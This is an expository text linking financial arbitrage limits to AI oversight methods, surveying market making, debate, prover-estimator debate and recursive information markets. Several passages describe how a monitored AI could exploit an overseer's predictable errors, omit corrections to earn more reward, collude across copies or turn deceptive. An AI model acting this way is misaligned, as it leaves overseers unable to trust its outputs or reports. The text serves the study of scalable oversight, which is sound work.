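Lamont and Thaler consider a similar explanation for Palm. In its first weeks of trading, an average of 19% of its publicly traded shares changed hands each day, which means many buyers must have planned to sell within days. Those buyers had little reason to care that buying 3Com shares would get them Palm shares for less in several months.

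### When investors withdraw their money

Traders can also lose their funding just when an error is largest. Shleifer and Vishny point out that most people who can recognise a pricing error are specialists who manage other people's money. Their investors do not understand the trades and judge the specialists by past returns. These investors cannot tell a specialist whose bet has temporarily gone wrong from one who has no skill, so withdrawing their money can be reasonable.

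In the model, an asset is worth 100 in total. The specialists know this, and everyone else will learn it in the third period. In the first period, pessimistic noise traders spend only 70 on the asset. The specialists spend all 20 they have, so the price is 70 + 20 = 90 and the specialists own 22.2% of the asset.

In the second period, the noise traders may recognise their mistake, which returns the price to 100. But they may become more pessimistic and spend only 60. Suppose that they do, and that investors withdraw 20 cents for every dollar the specialists have lost. If the new price is p, the specialists' holding is worth 20p/90 before any withdrawals, and their loss is 20 − 20p/90. The price is again the total that both groups spend, so

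p = 60 + 20p/90 − 0.2 × (20 − 20p/90),

which gives p = 76.4. The specialists must sell some of the asset to pay their investors, which lowers the price and increases the loss on what they still hold. As a result, each further dollar of pessimism among the noise traders lowers the price by $1.36.

The table shows the second period under different assumptions about the investors. Shleifer and Vishny use the numbers in the third row, and the other rows follow from the same equations.

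| Investors' response to each dollar lost | Price | Specialists' money | Share of the asset they own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it | 80.0 | 20.0 | 25.0% |
| Do nothing | 77.1 | 17.1 | 22.2% |
| Withdraw another $0.20 | 76.4 | 16.4 | 21.4% |
| Withdraw another $1 | 72.0 | 12.0 | 16.7% |
| Withdraw another $2 | 60.0 | 0 | 0% |

Someone who buys at 76.4 will gain 31% by the third period, compared with 11% for someone who bought at 90. The specialists know this, but they have to sell. In this example, however, withdrawals lower the price by less than 1 from what it would be if investors did nothing. The effect is large only if investors react much more strongly.

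The possibility of a further fall can also distort the price beforehand. If the specialists think a further fall is more than 35% likely, they keep some money in reserve. At 50%, they spend only 17.4 in the first period, and the first price is 87.4 instead of 90.

Something like this happened to Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund that had bet on the gap between Royal Dutch and Shell. According to Thaler, the gap was relatively wide when the fund got into trouble in August 1998. The fund had to reduce its bet when it might otherwise have increased it.

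Specialists can protect themselves by arranging funding that investors can't withdraw. In Hombert and Thesmar's model in *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, some specialists always obtain funding, even when outsiders know little about the market. The model predicts that specialists with stable funding will recover more strongly after a bad period. But investors who agree not to withdraw want compensation for the risk of being stuck with a bad manager. *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup* estimates that such agreements reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Managers of new funds still give up an average of 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation, and those who survive the first year give up 0.80.

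Shleifer and Vishny also use their argument to predict which anomalies will last. Specialists cannot spread their money widely, so they avoid bets with volatile returns even when the volatility is unrelated to the wider market. For example, stocks that were cheap relative to their companies' assets had beaten the S&P 500 index over long periods, but had only about a 60% chance of beating it in any one year. This fits McLean and Pontiff's later finding that anomalies kept more of their returns in stocks that are costly or risky to trade.

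### Efficiency, inexploitability and adequacy

Yudkowsky distinguishes relative efficiency from inexploitability, a weaker property that people easily confuse with it. A market is inexploitable if nobody can profit from its predictable errors. An efficient market is inexploitable, but an inexploitable market need not be efficient.

He gives the example of a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who believe that prices can only rise, and 10,000 fund managers who expect them to fall. The optimists bid against one another until half of them drop out. The fund managers can refuse to buy, but they cannot borrow a house and sell it, so they cannot push the price down. They could, however, buy any house that was too cheap, so the town will have many overpriced houses and few underpriced ones. Anyone thinking of buying has good reason to doubt the price.

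Whether the market for Palm shares was efficient depends on the definition. It was close to efficient by Jensen's definition, which allows any error too expensive to trade on. In Yudkowsky's terms it was close to inexploitable but not efficient, because anyone who did the arithmetic could predict that Palm would fall relative to 3Com.

Fees can have the same effect as a ban on short selling. During the 2016 US presidential election, Yudkowsky saw Hillary Clinton's chances priced at 60% on PredictIt, a small American prediction market, and at 80% on Betfair, a larger international one. Buying Clinton on PredictIt for 60 cents and Donald Trump on Betfair for 20 would have returned a dollar for every 80 cents spent, whichever candidate won. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, and limited each bet to $850. Without these rules, he argues, traders would have closed the gap.

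Currency markets can contain similar gaps. Someone with dollars can lend them for a year, or buy euros, lend those, and agree today on the rate for changing them back. Both plans pay a known number of dollars, so they should pay the same. Economists call this condition covered interest parity. *The Value of Arbitrage*, by Davila, Graves and Parlatore, estimates what society would gain if traders closed violations of this condition and the price gaps of several dual-listed companies. It finds that closing a gap of a given size brings a larger gain in more liquid markets, so the size of a pricing error does not by itself show how much it matters.

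Yudkowsky's third term, adequacy, concerns what a system achieves. For example, a system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every visible opportunity to do so. Suppose researchers mostly want citations and their funders mostly want prestige. A cheap project that would save many lives but bring neither may remain undone, even though everyone involved is competing hard. An outsider who notices the project can't easily get it done, because it needs a researcher and a funder, who both want something else. So the absence of a project is weak evidence that it isn't worth doing.

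### Unexploited errors in an overseer

None of these works discusses AI overseers, so the lessons that follow are inferences. First, an overseer may have large, predictable errors even if no system has ever exploited them. Palm's price fell relative to 3Com's as more Palm shares became available to borrow, although investors could have calculated the mispricing from public information on the first day. Similarly, a system might know about an overseer's error long before a new tool or permission lets it produce the outputs that the overseer overrates.

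An error that the system cannot act on does no harm through the system's choices. For example, if an overseer overrates programs in a language the system cannot write, the error does not affect which output the system picks. The error can still do harm in other ways, such as when people use the same scores to choose between suppliers.

A check that corrects errors in only one direction leaves the errors in the other. Suppose an overseer overrates half of a system's outputs by 10 points and underrates the other half by 10, so its average error is zero. The system can appeal scores that are too low, but nobody challenges scores that are too high. If every appeal succeeds, the underestimates disappear and the overseer overrates the outputs by 5 points on average.

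An overseer that knows about this bias can allow for it. Lamont and Thaler describe a 1987 model by Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia in which limits on short selling do not make stocks overpriced, because uninformed traders realise that some bad news is missing from the price and adjust for it. The overseer could likewise subtract 5 points from every score after the appeals. Its average error would again be zero, but it would overrate half of the outputs by 5 points and underrate the other half by 5. The system could still distinguish the overrated outputs from the underrated ones.

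## Oversight methods built on betting and prediction

An appeals process does not correct an overseer's errors when nobody gains by reporting them. Developers could instead reward a second AI model for exposing errors in either direction, much as a prediction market pays its traders. Researchers have designed several such methods and tried some on language models.

### Predicting a person's final belief

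*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training two models together. The market maker predicts what a person will believe about a question after reading all the arguments. The trader then writes an argument, and gets a larger reward the further it moves the market maker's prediction. They repeat this until the prediction settles. The person then reads the arguments and states a final probability, and training rewards the market maker for how close each of its predictions was to that probability.

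Suppose the question is whether a software patch is safe to install, and the person ends up at 0.60.

| Trader's argument | Prediction before | Prediction after | Trader earns | Error of the earlier prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch sends passwords to an outside server | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| That code runs only in test mode, with made-up passwords | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
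| A user could switch on test mode by mistake | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Nothing new | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Training penalises the opening prediction of 0.90 along with the others, so the market maker learns to predict the outcome of the whole exchange. Eventually it should predict 0.60 at the start. The remark about passwords should then leave that prediction unchanged, because it already accounts for the reply. At that point the developers discard the trader and use the market maker to answer questions.

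The name comes from a prediction market in which traders can influence the event they are betting on. They can profit from any price that doesn't reflect what they might do, so a stable price must already reflect all of their possible influence. Hubinger replaces the event with a person's opinion, and the traders' influence with arguments.

If training fully succeeds, a trader that could predict the direction of the market maker's error would collect the reward by making the argument that exposes the error. The estimate then seems to meet all three requirements relative to the trader, as long as the trader can put its reasoning into words. But X here is the person's final belief, not the output's true value. The estimate also protects against a monitored system only if that system is no better than the trader at finding arguments.

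### When the final belief is wrong

People may settle on a falsehood. Hubinger accepts that a bad argument could convince someone even after they have heard every reply. A commenter described a worse case, in which the first argument persuades the person to take an extreme view and read nothing further, which would make the prediction perfectly stable. Hubinger's partial remedy is cross-examination. Each argument comes with a copy of the trader from when it wrote the argument. In later rounds, the trader can question or inspect that copy and earn a reward for exposing a lie. This helps only with lies that questioning or inspection can reveal.

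Some questions also take too long to settle. Another commenter asked what would have happened if someone in 1690 had asked such a system whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question that still confuses people after centuries of argument. Hubinger replied that it would depend on how neural networks generalise beyond their training. He guessed that simply scaling up current methods would produce a deceptive model.

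The method also needs a trader that optimizes only for the current round. Katja Grace earlier suggested paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind, but Christiano abandoned the idea because the liar would earn the most by splitting the information into tiny pieces. Hubinger answers that most training methods already need models to ignore some future rewards. He expects that checking whether a model plans ahead at all will be easier than checking how far ahead it plans.

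One commenter doubted that training would produce such a trader, and gave an example. Suppose someone tosses 1,000 coins and 530 land heads. The person can look at only one coin per round, and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. After seeing five heads and five tails, the person answers 500. A trader that reveals a random coin each round moves the person's answer by 0.5 every time, so it keeps earning. The market maker has no incentive to say 530, because the person will not come to believe it. The trader has no incentive to help the market maker, because it would earn nothing if the market maker were right from the start. Hubinger replied that a trader focused on the current round would treat the market maker as fixed and ignore how its own habits had shaped the market maker's training. When the commenter asked how anyone would train such a model, Hubinger suggested supervising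 its reasoning with transparency tools, and said that nobody yet knew whether this would work.

The sharpest disagreement was about how deep an argument market making can handle compared with debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In debate, two models defend opposing answers and a person judges. Suppose the question is the total of 1,024 numbers and the person can add only two at a time. One debater states the total of each half, and the other picks the half it disputes. After ten such splits, they are arguing about a single number, which the person can check. In market making, the person has no reason to believe a claim about half the list, so the trader has to go through all 1,023 additions. The commenter matched debate to the complexity class PSPACE and market making to NP, which is probably smaller.

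Hubinger replied by letting the trader cite the market maker's own predictions about shorter lists. The person can check a list of one number directly. If the predictions for all shorter lists are right, the trader can expose any wrong total by citing the predictions for the two halves and adding them. So a market maker that leaves the trader nothing to exploit must get every total right immediately.

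The commenter objected that the citations could be circular. A market maker might predict that 2 + 5 is 8 and that 8 − 5 is 2, and a trader could use each prediction to support the other. The two predictions are consistent with each other, like prices that allow no arbitrage, but both are wrong. Hubinger agreed that the method needs questions that break down into smaller ones. It is obvious which question is smaller in arithmetic, but often not in a dispute about whether a plan is safe.

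### Trials of market making

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that freely available language models could play both roles, but it left out the training and did not measure how well the method works.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested 16 models on five sets of questions with known answers. Each model gave a judgement with a probability, argued against that judgement as the trader, and then judged again. The process stopped after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the first judgement to the last, in percentage points, for three of the five sets.

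| Models | Common misconceptions | Common sense | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.7 | +10.0 |
| Llama (4 models) | +5.0 | +0.9 | −0.9 |

Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Medium-sized models tended to gain the most. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gained 20 points on the justice set, while GPT-OSS-120B, one of the largest models, lost accuracy on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues suggest that large models start out more accurate and have less room to improve.

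The gains are weak evidence for Hubinger's proposal. Gho and colleagues did not train either role, so no trader learned to find the most profitable arguments, and no person supplied a final belief. Some of the improvement may come from giving a model more time to think. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, but they assumed that both roles acted in good faith, and an overseer has to withstand a system that does not.

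### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate can fail when both debaters know that an argument is flawed but neither can find the flaw. Suppose a debater claims that a number x is prime, when it is really the product of two enormous primes. The debater splits the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that x is not prime, so they know that one of the ten claims is false. Finding the false claim would require factoring x, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. The opponent can only pick a range at random, and will probably pick one without a factor. Beth Barnes named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after encountering it in experiments with human debaters.

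Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, replace the opponent with an estimator, which only has to say how likely each claim is. The debate then runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator states the probability that the answer is yes, and the prover earns a small opening reward in proportion to the probability on its own answer.
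2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims, with a rule for combining their answers.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every possible combination of answers. Together with the rule, these imply a new probability for the claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference times a stake. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount. The estimator's gains and losses are the reverse.
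5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that.
6. After the last split, a person judges the remaining subclaim. The prover gains or loses the gap between the person's verdict and the estimator's probability.

The estimator can now handle the false claim about x without finding a factor. It assigns probability 0 to x being prime and probability 0.1 to the smaller factor being in each of the ten ranges. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison in step 4. Each range has a 0.9 chance of containing no factor. If the prover picks a range and challenges 0.9 as too low, it will gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, as relative efficiency requires.

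### What the two sides can guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with d rounds of splitting. Both depend on ρ, which measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its subclaims. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round.

Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For every prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most

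c / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where c is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator does more computing. Completeness protects an honest prover. If it can answer every subclaim it raises, and its argument is stable enough, it expects at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever the estimator does. A prover therefore does best, up to the margin, by answering correctly.

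A single round with ρ = 4 shows why the estimator cannot gain by lying to an honest prover. Suppose the estimator gives probability 0 to a true claim, so the prover doesn't get its opening reward of 1/16. If the estimator then gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, they imply that the claim is true, and the estimator loses 1/4 for the contradiction. To avoid the contradiction, it must be wrong by at least 0.25 about some subclaim. The prover picks that subclaim, the person judges it at a stake of 1, and the estimator again loses at least 1/4.

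The person makes only one judgement per debate, and the honest prover has to solve only the subclaims it raises. The estimator has a harder job. The proof gives it a circuit whose size is of the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question and each step may consult the prover's own abilities. With three subclaims per split, 2^(3q) is 512. With ten, it is about a billion, so the prover has to split claims into a few parts at a time. The margin η also has to be smaller than the honest prover's reward. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, that reward is about one in four million, and 1/η² is then above ten trillion. This is a bound for the worst case, and a trained estimator might need much less.

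The proof also gives developers no practical way to obtain the estimator. A suitable estimator exists because, as with multicalibration, a limited number of corrections is enough to achieve outcome indistinguishability, in this case against tests built from the prover's abilities. But each correction requires the true answers, which nobody could feasibly compute, so developers have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator about as good.

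### Arguments that depend on every step

An argument is ρ-stable if the main claim has at most a ρε probability of being answered wrongly whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being answered wrongly. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn it, errors must affect a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a claim depends on 100 steps all being right, ρ is 100.

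A prover with a correct 100-step proof can therefore lose. If the estimator claims that exactly one step is wrong and that it could be any of them, its probability for each step is only 0.01 too low, so the prover gains almost nothing by pointing to one. An honest estimator gives the same answer about the factors of x, so the method cannot distinguish the sound argument from the flawed one and rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting both the safe choice, and suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean.

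Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the first version of the method in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied in the comments that the method did not solve her original examples. She had always wanted a way to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, which rejecting everything suspicious does not provide. She also called the stability condition strong, because it excludes any argument in which errors accumulate. Irving agreed that the work should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

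Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected a mistake in the main theorem of the first version. That version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, while the corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose a main claim about a drug needs most of nine studies to be sound, and all nine are. If the estimator assigns each study a 10% chance of being flawed, regardless of whether earlier ones are flawed, the chance it gives that most are flawed is below 0.1%. If it models flaws as coming in groups of five, that chance can reach 18%, although each study's overall chance is still 10%. The first definition could therefore make an argument look much more stable than it was.

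The corrected theory gives an estimator that approximately meets all three requirements relative to one fixed prover. The prover cannot profit from predicting the estimator's errors on average, on subclaims the prover selects, or after any reasoning within its modelled abilities. The guarantee requires the questions to come from a fixed source, so it does not cover a system that chooses which questions it faces. It also allows the estimator to fail on individual questions.

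Irving wrote that the method also needs some rule by which the estimator knows what the prover knows. Two copies of one model might satisfy this, but a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator had no defence against. The person's verdicts have to be right too. A commenter asked what happens if people consistently find cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones, and Irving acknowledged that such a bias can break the method. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise lists good human input among the things debate needs, along with assurance that training explores enough possible behaviour.

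### Random checks in place of estimates

Four of the same researchers published a simpler method for the same class of stable arguments in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026). The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. The second debater then works out how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, the first debater loses. Otherwise the second debater picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues from there until a person judges the last one.

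Suppose the first debater says that two thirds of the papers on a subject support a claim, when fewer than half do. It must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so a paper picked at random from those it listed as supporting the claim has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie. If it had said that 50 out of 99 papers supported the claim, a single misreported paper could change the conclusion, and the debater would lose for relying on an argument that is so sensitive to small errors.

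One run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 rounds, that is 1 in 64, and 300 runs would catch the false answer 99% of the time. This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other one does. In the earlier method, the right estimator depended on the prover's strategy. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can only access human judgement by asking questions. For an argument with ρ = 4 and three rounds, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 52 judgements.

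The second debater never has to estimate which subclaims are false. The first debater may know exactly where its argument is wrong, but it cannot predict which part the second will check. With repeated checks, the overseer can therefore reach a verdict that is almost always right, even without relative efficiency on the individual steps.

### Training a prover and an estimator

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) implements the earlier method with small Llama models, starting at 1 billion parameters. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and a stronger language model stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates to lower its Brier score, and updated the prover after every fifth batch to increase its reward.

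Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behaviour barely changed during training. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's estimates were nearly all close to 0.5.

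Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory do not necessarily give models something they can learn by ordinary training. They may be right, but a simpler possible explanation is that the models could not yet break a claim into sensible parts, so the incentives were never properly tested. Guan and Hou themselves list the models' size and the shallow debates among the study's limitations, and they did not test the method against obfuscated arguments.

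### Paying for corrections

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, by Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Long Tran-Thanh, begins with a problem that arises whenever someone pays for information right after reading it. The paper gives a numerical example, applied here to 4,800 boilers.

| Boilers | Number | Fail within a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crack reported | 4,500 | 360 | 8% |
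| Crack reported, in the pressure vessel | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Crack reported, only in the outer casing | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 4,800 | 480 | 10% |

A person rating an AI model's answers starts by giving a boiler a 0.1 chance of failing. If the model reports a crack, the rater's estimate rises to 0.4. If the model adds that the crack is only in the casing, the estimate falls to 0.2. The model has both facts and can include or omit the second.

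Suppose the rater rewards the model for the expected improvement in the logarithmic score, judged by the rater's beliefs at that moment. Reporting the crack alone then seems to improve the score by 0.31, and reporting both the crack and the correction by only 0.04, so the model receives seven times the reward for leaving out the correction. Given both facts, however, reporting the crack alone made the expected score worse by 0.05, and adding the correction would have improved it by 0.09.

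Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose one remedy for people who train models and another for buyers of information. A buyer cannot judge information without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. The existing Information Bazaar system solves this by having a language model act as an inspector, which reads the information and decides whether the buyer should purchase it. But the inspector may be in the same position as the rater, with a crack report and no correction. Recursive inspection lets the inspector buy further information about whether the first piece is worth having. Another inspector can then do the same for that purchase, and so on down to a fixed depth.

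The inspectors have to pass the information they buy on to the buyer. Suppose a buyer can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. Two sellers offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and a third offers the inspector the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the inspector uses this last fact only to decide what to buy, the buyer avoids legumes and eats rice. If the inspector passes it on, the buyer eats boiled legumes, the best choice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before seeing any offers, a perfectly rational buyer would expect to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other in which each decision uses only the information bought to support it. They have also built a working server for such a market.

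For training, they generalise market making beyond yes-or-no questions. Copies of the same model add information one after another until none expects to gain by adding more. The rater then measures how much each contribution improved the decision, judged by everything the rater has learned by the end. In the boiler example, a copy that reported only the crack would lose 0.05, and the next copy would gain 0.09 by correcting it. The first copy does better by reporting both facts, which gains it 0.04 and leaves the others with nothing to add.

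If every useful correction is easy to make, the rater's final belief should reflect whatever the copies know that bears on the decision. That belief would then meet all three requirements relative to the copies. This assumes that the rater draws every correct conclusion from the information and that the copies all know the same things. The number of copies also has to be open-ended, because a fixed group could collude to increase its total reward.

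Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that the method fails when the truth costs a lot to defend. Suppose the rater prefers option A, but B is better. One fact supports B, a second seems to refute the first, and a third refutes the second. The first two cost little to provide, but the third costs 100. A copy that provides the first fact can expect another to reply with the second, and cannot afford to answer with the third. So it stays silent and the rater chooses A, even though every copy has the information showing that B is better. The two researchers hope to prove that the loss from such silence never exceeds some measure of the cost of defending the right answer, but they have not yet done so.
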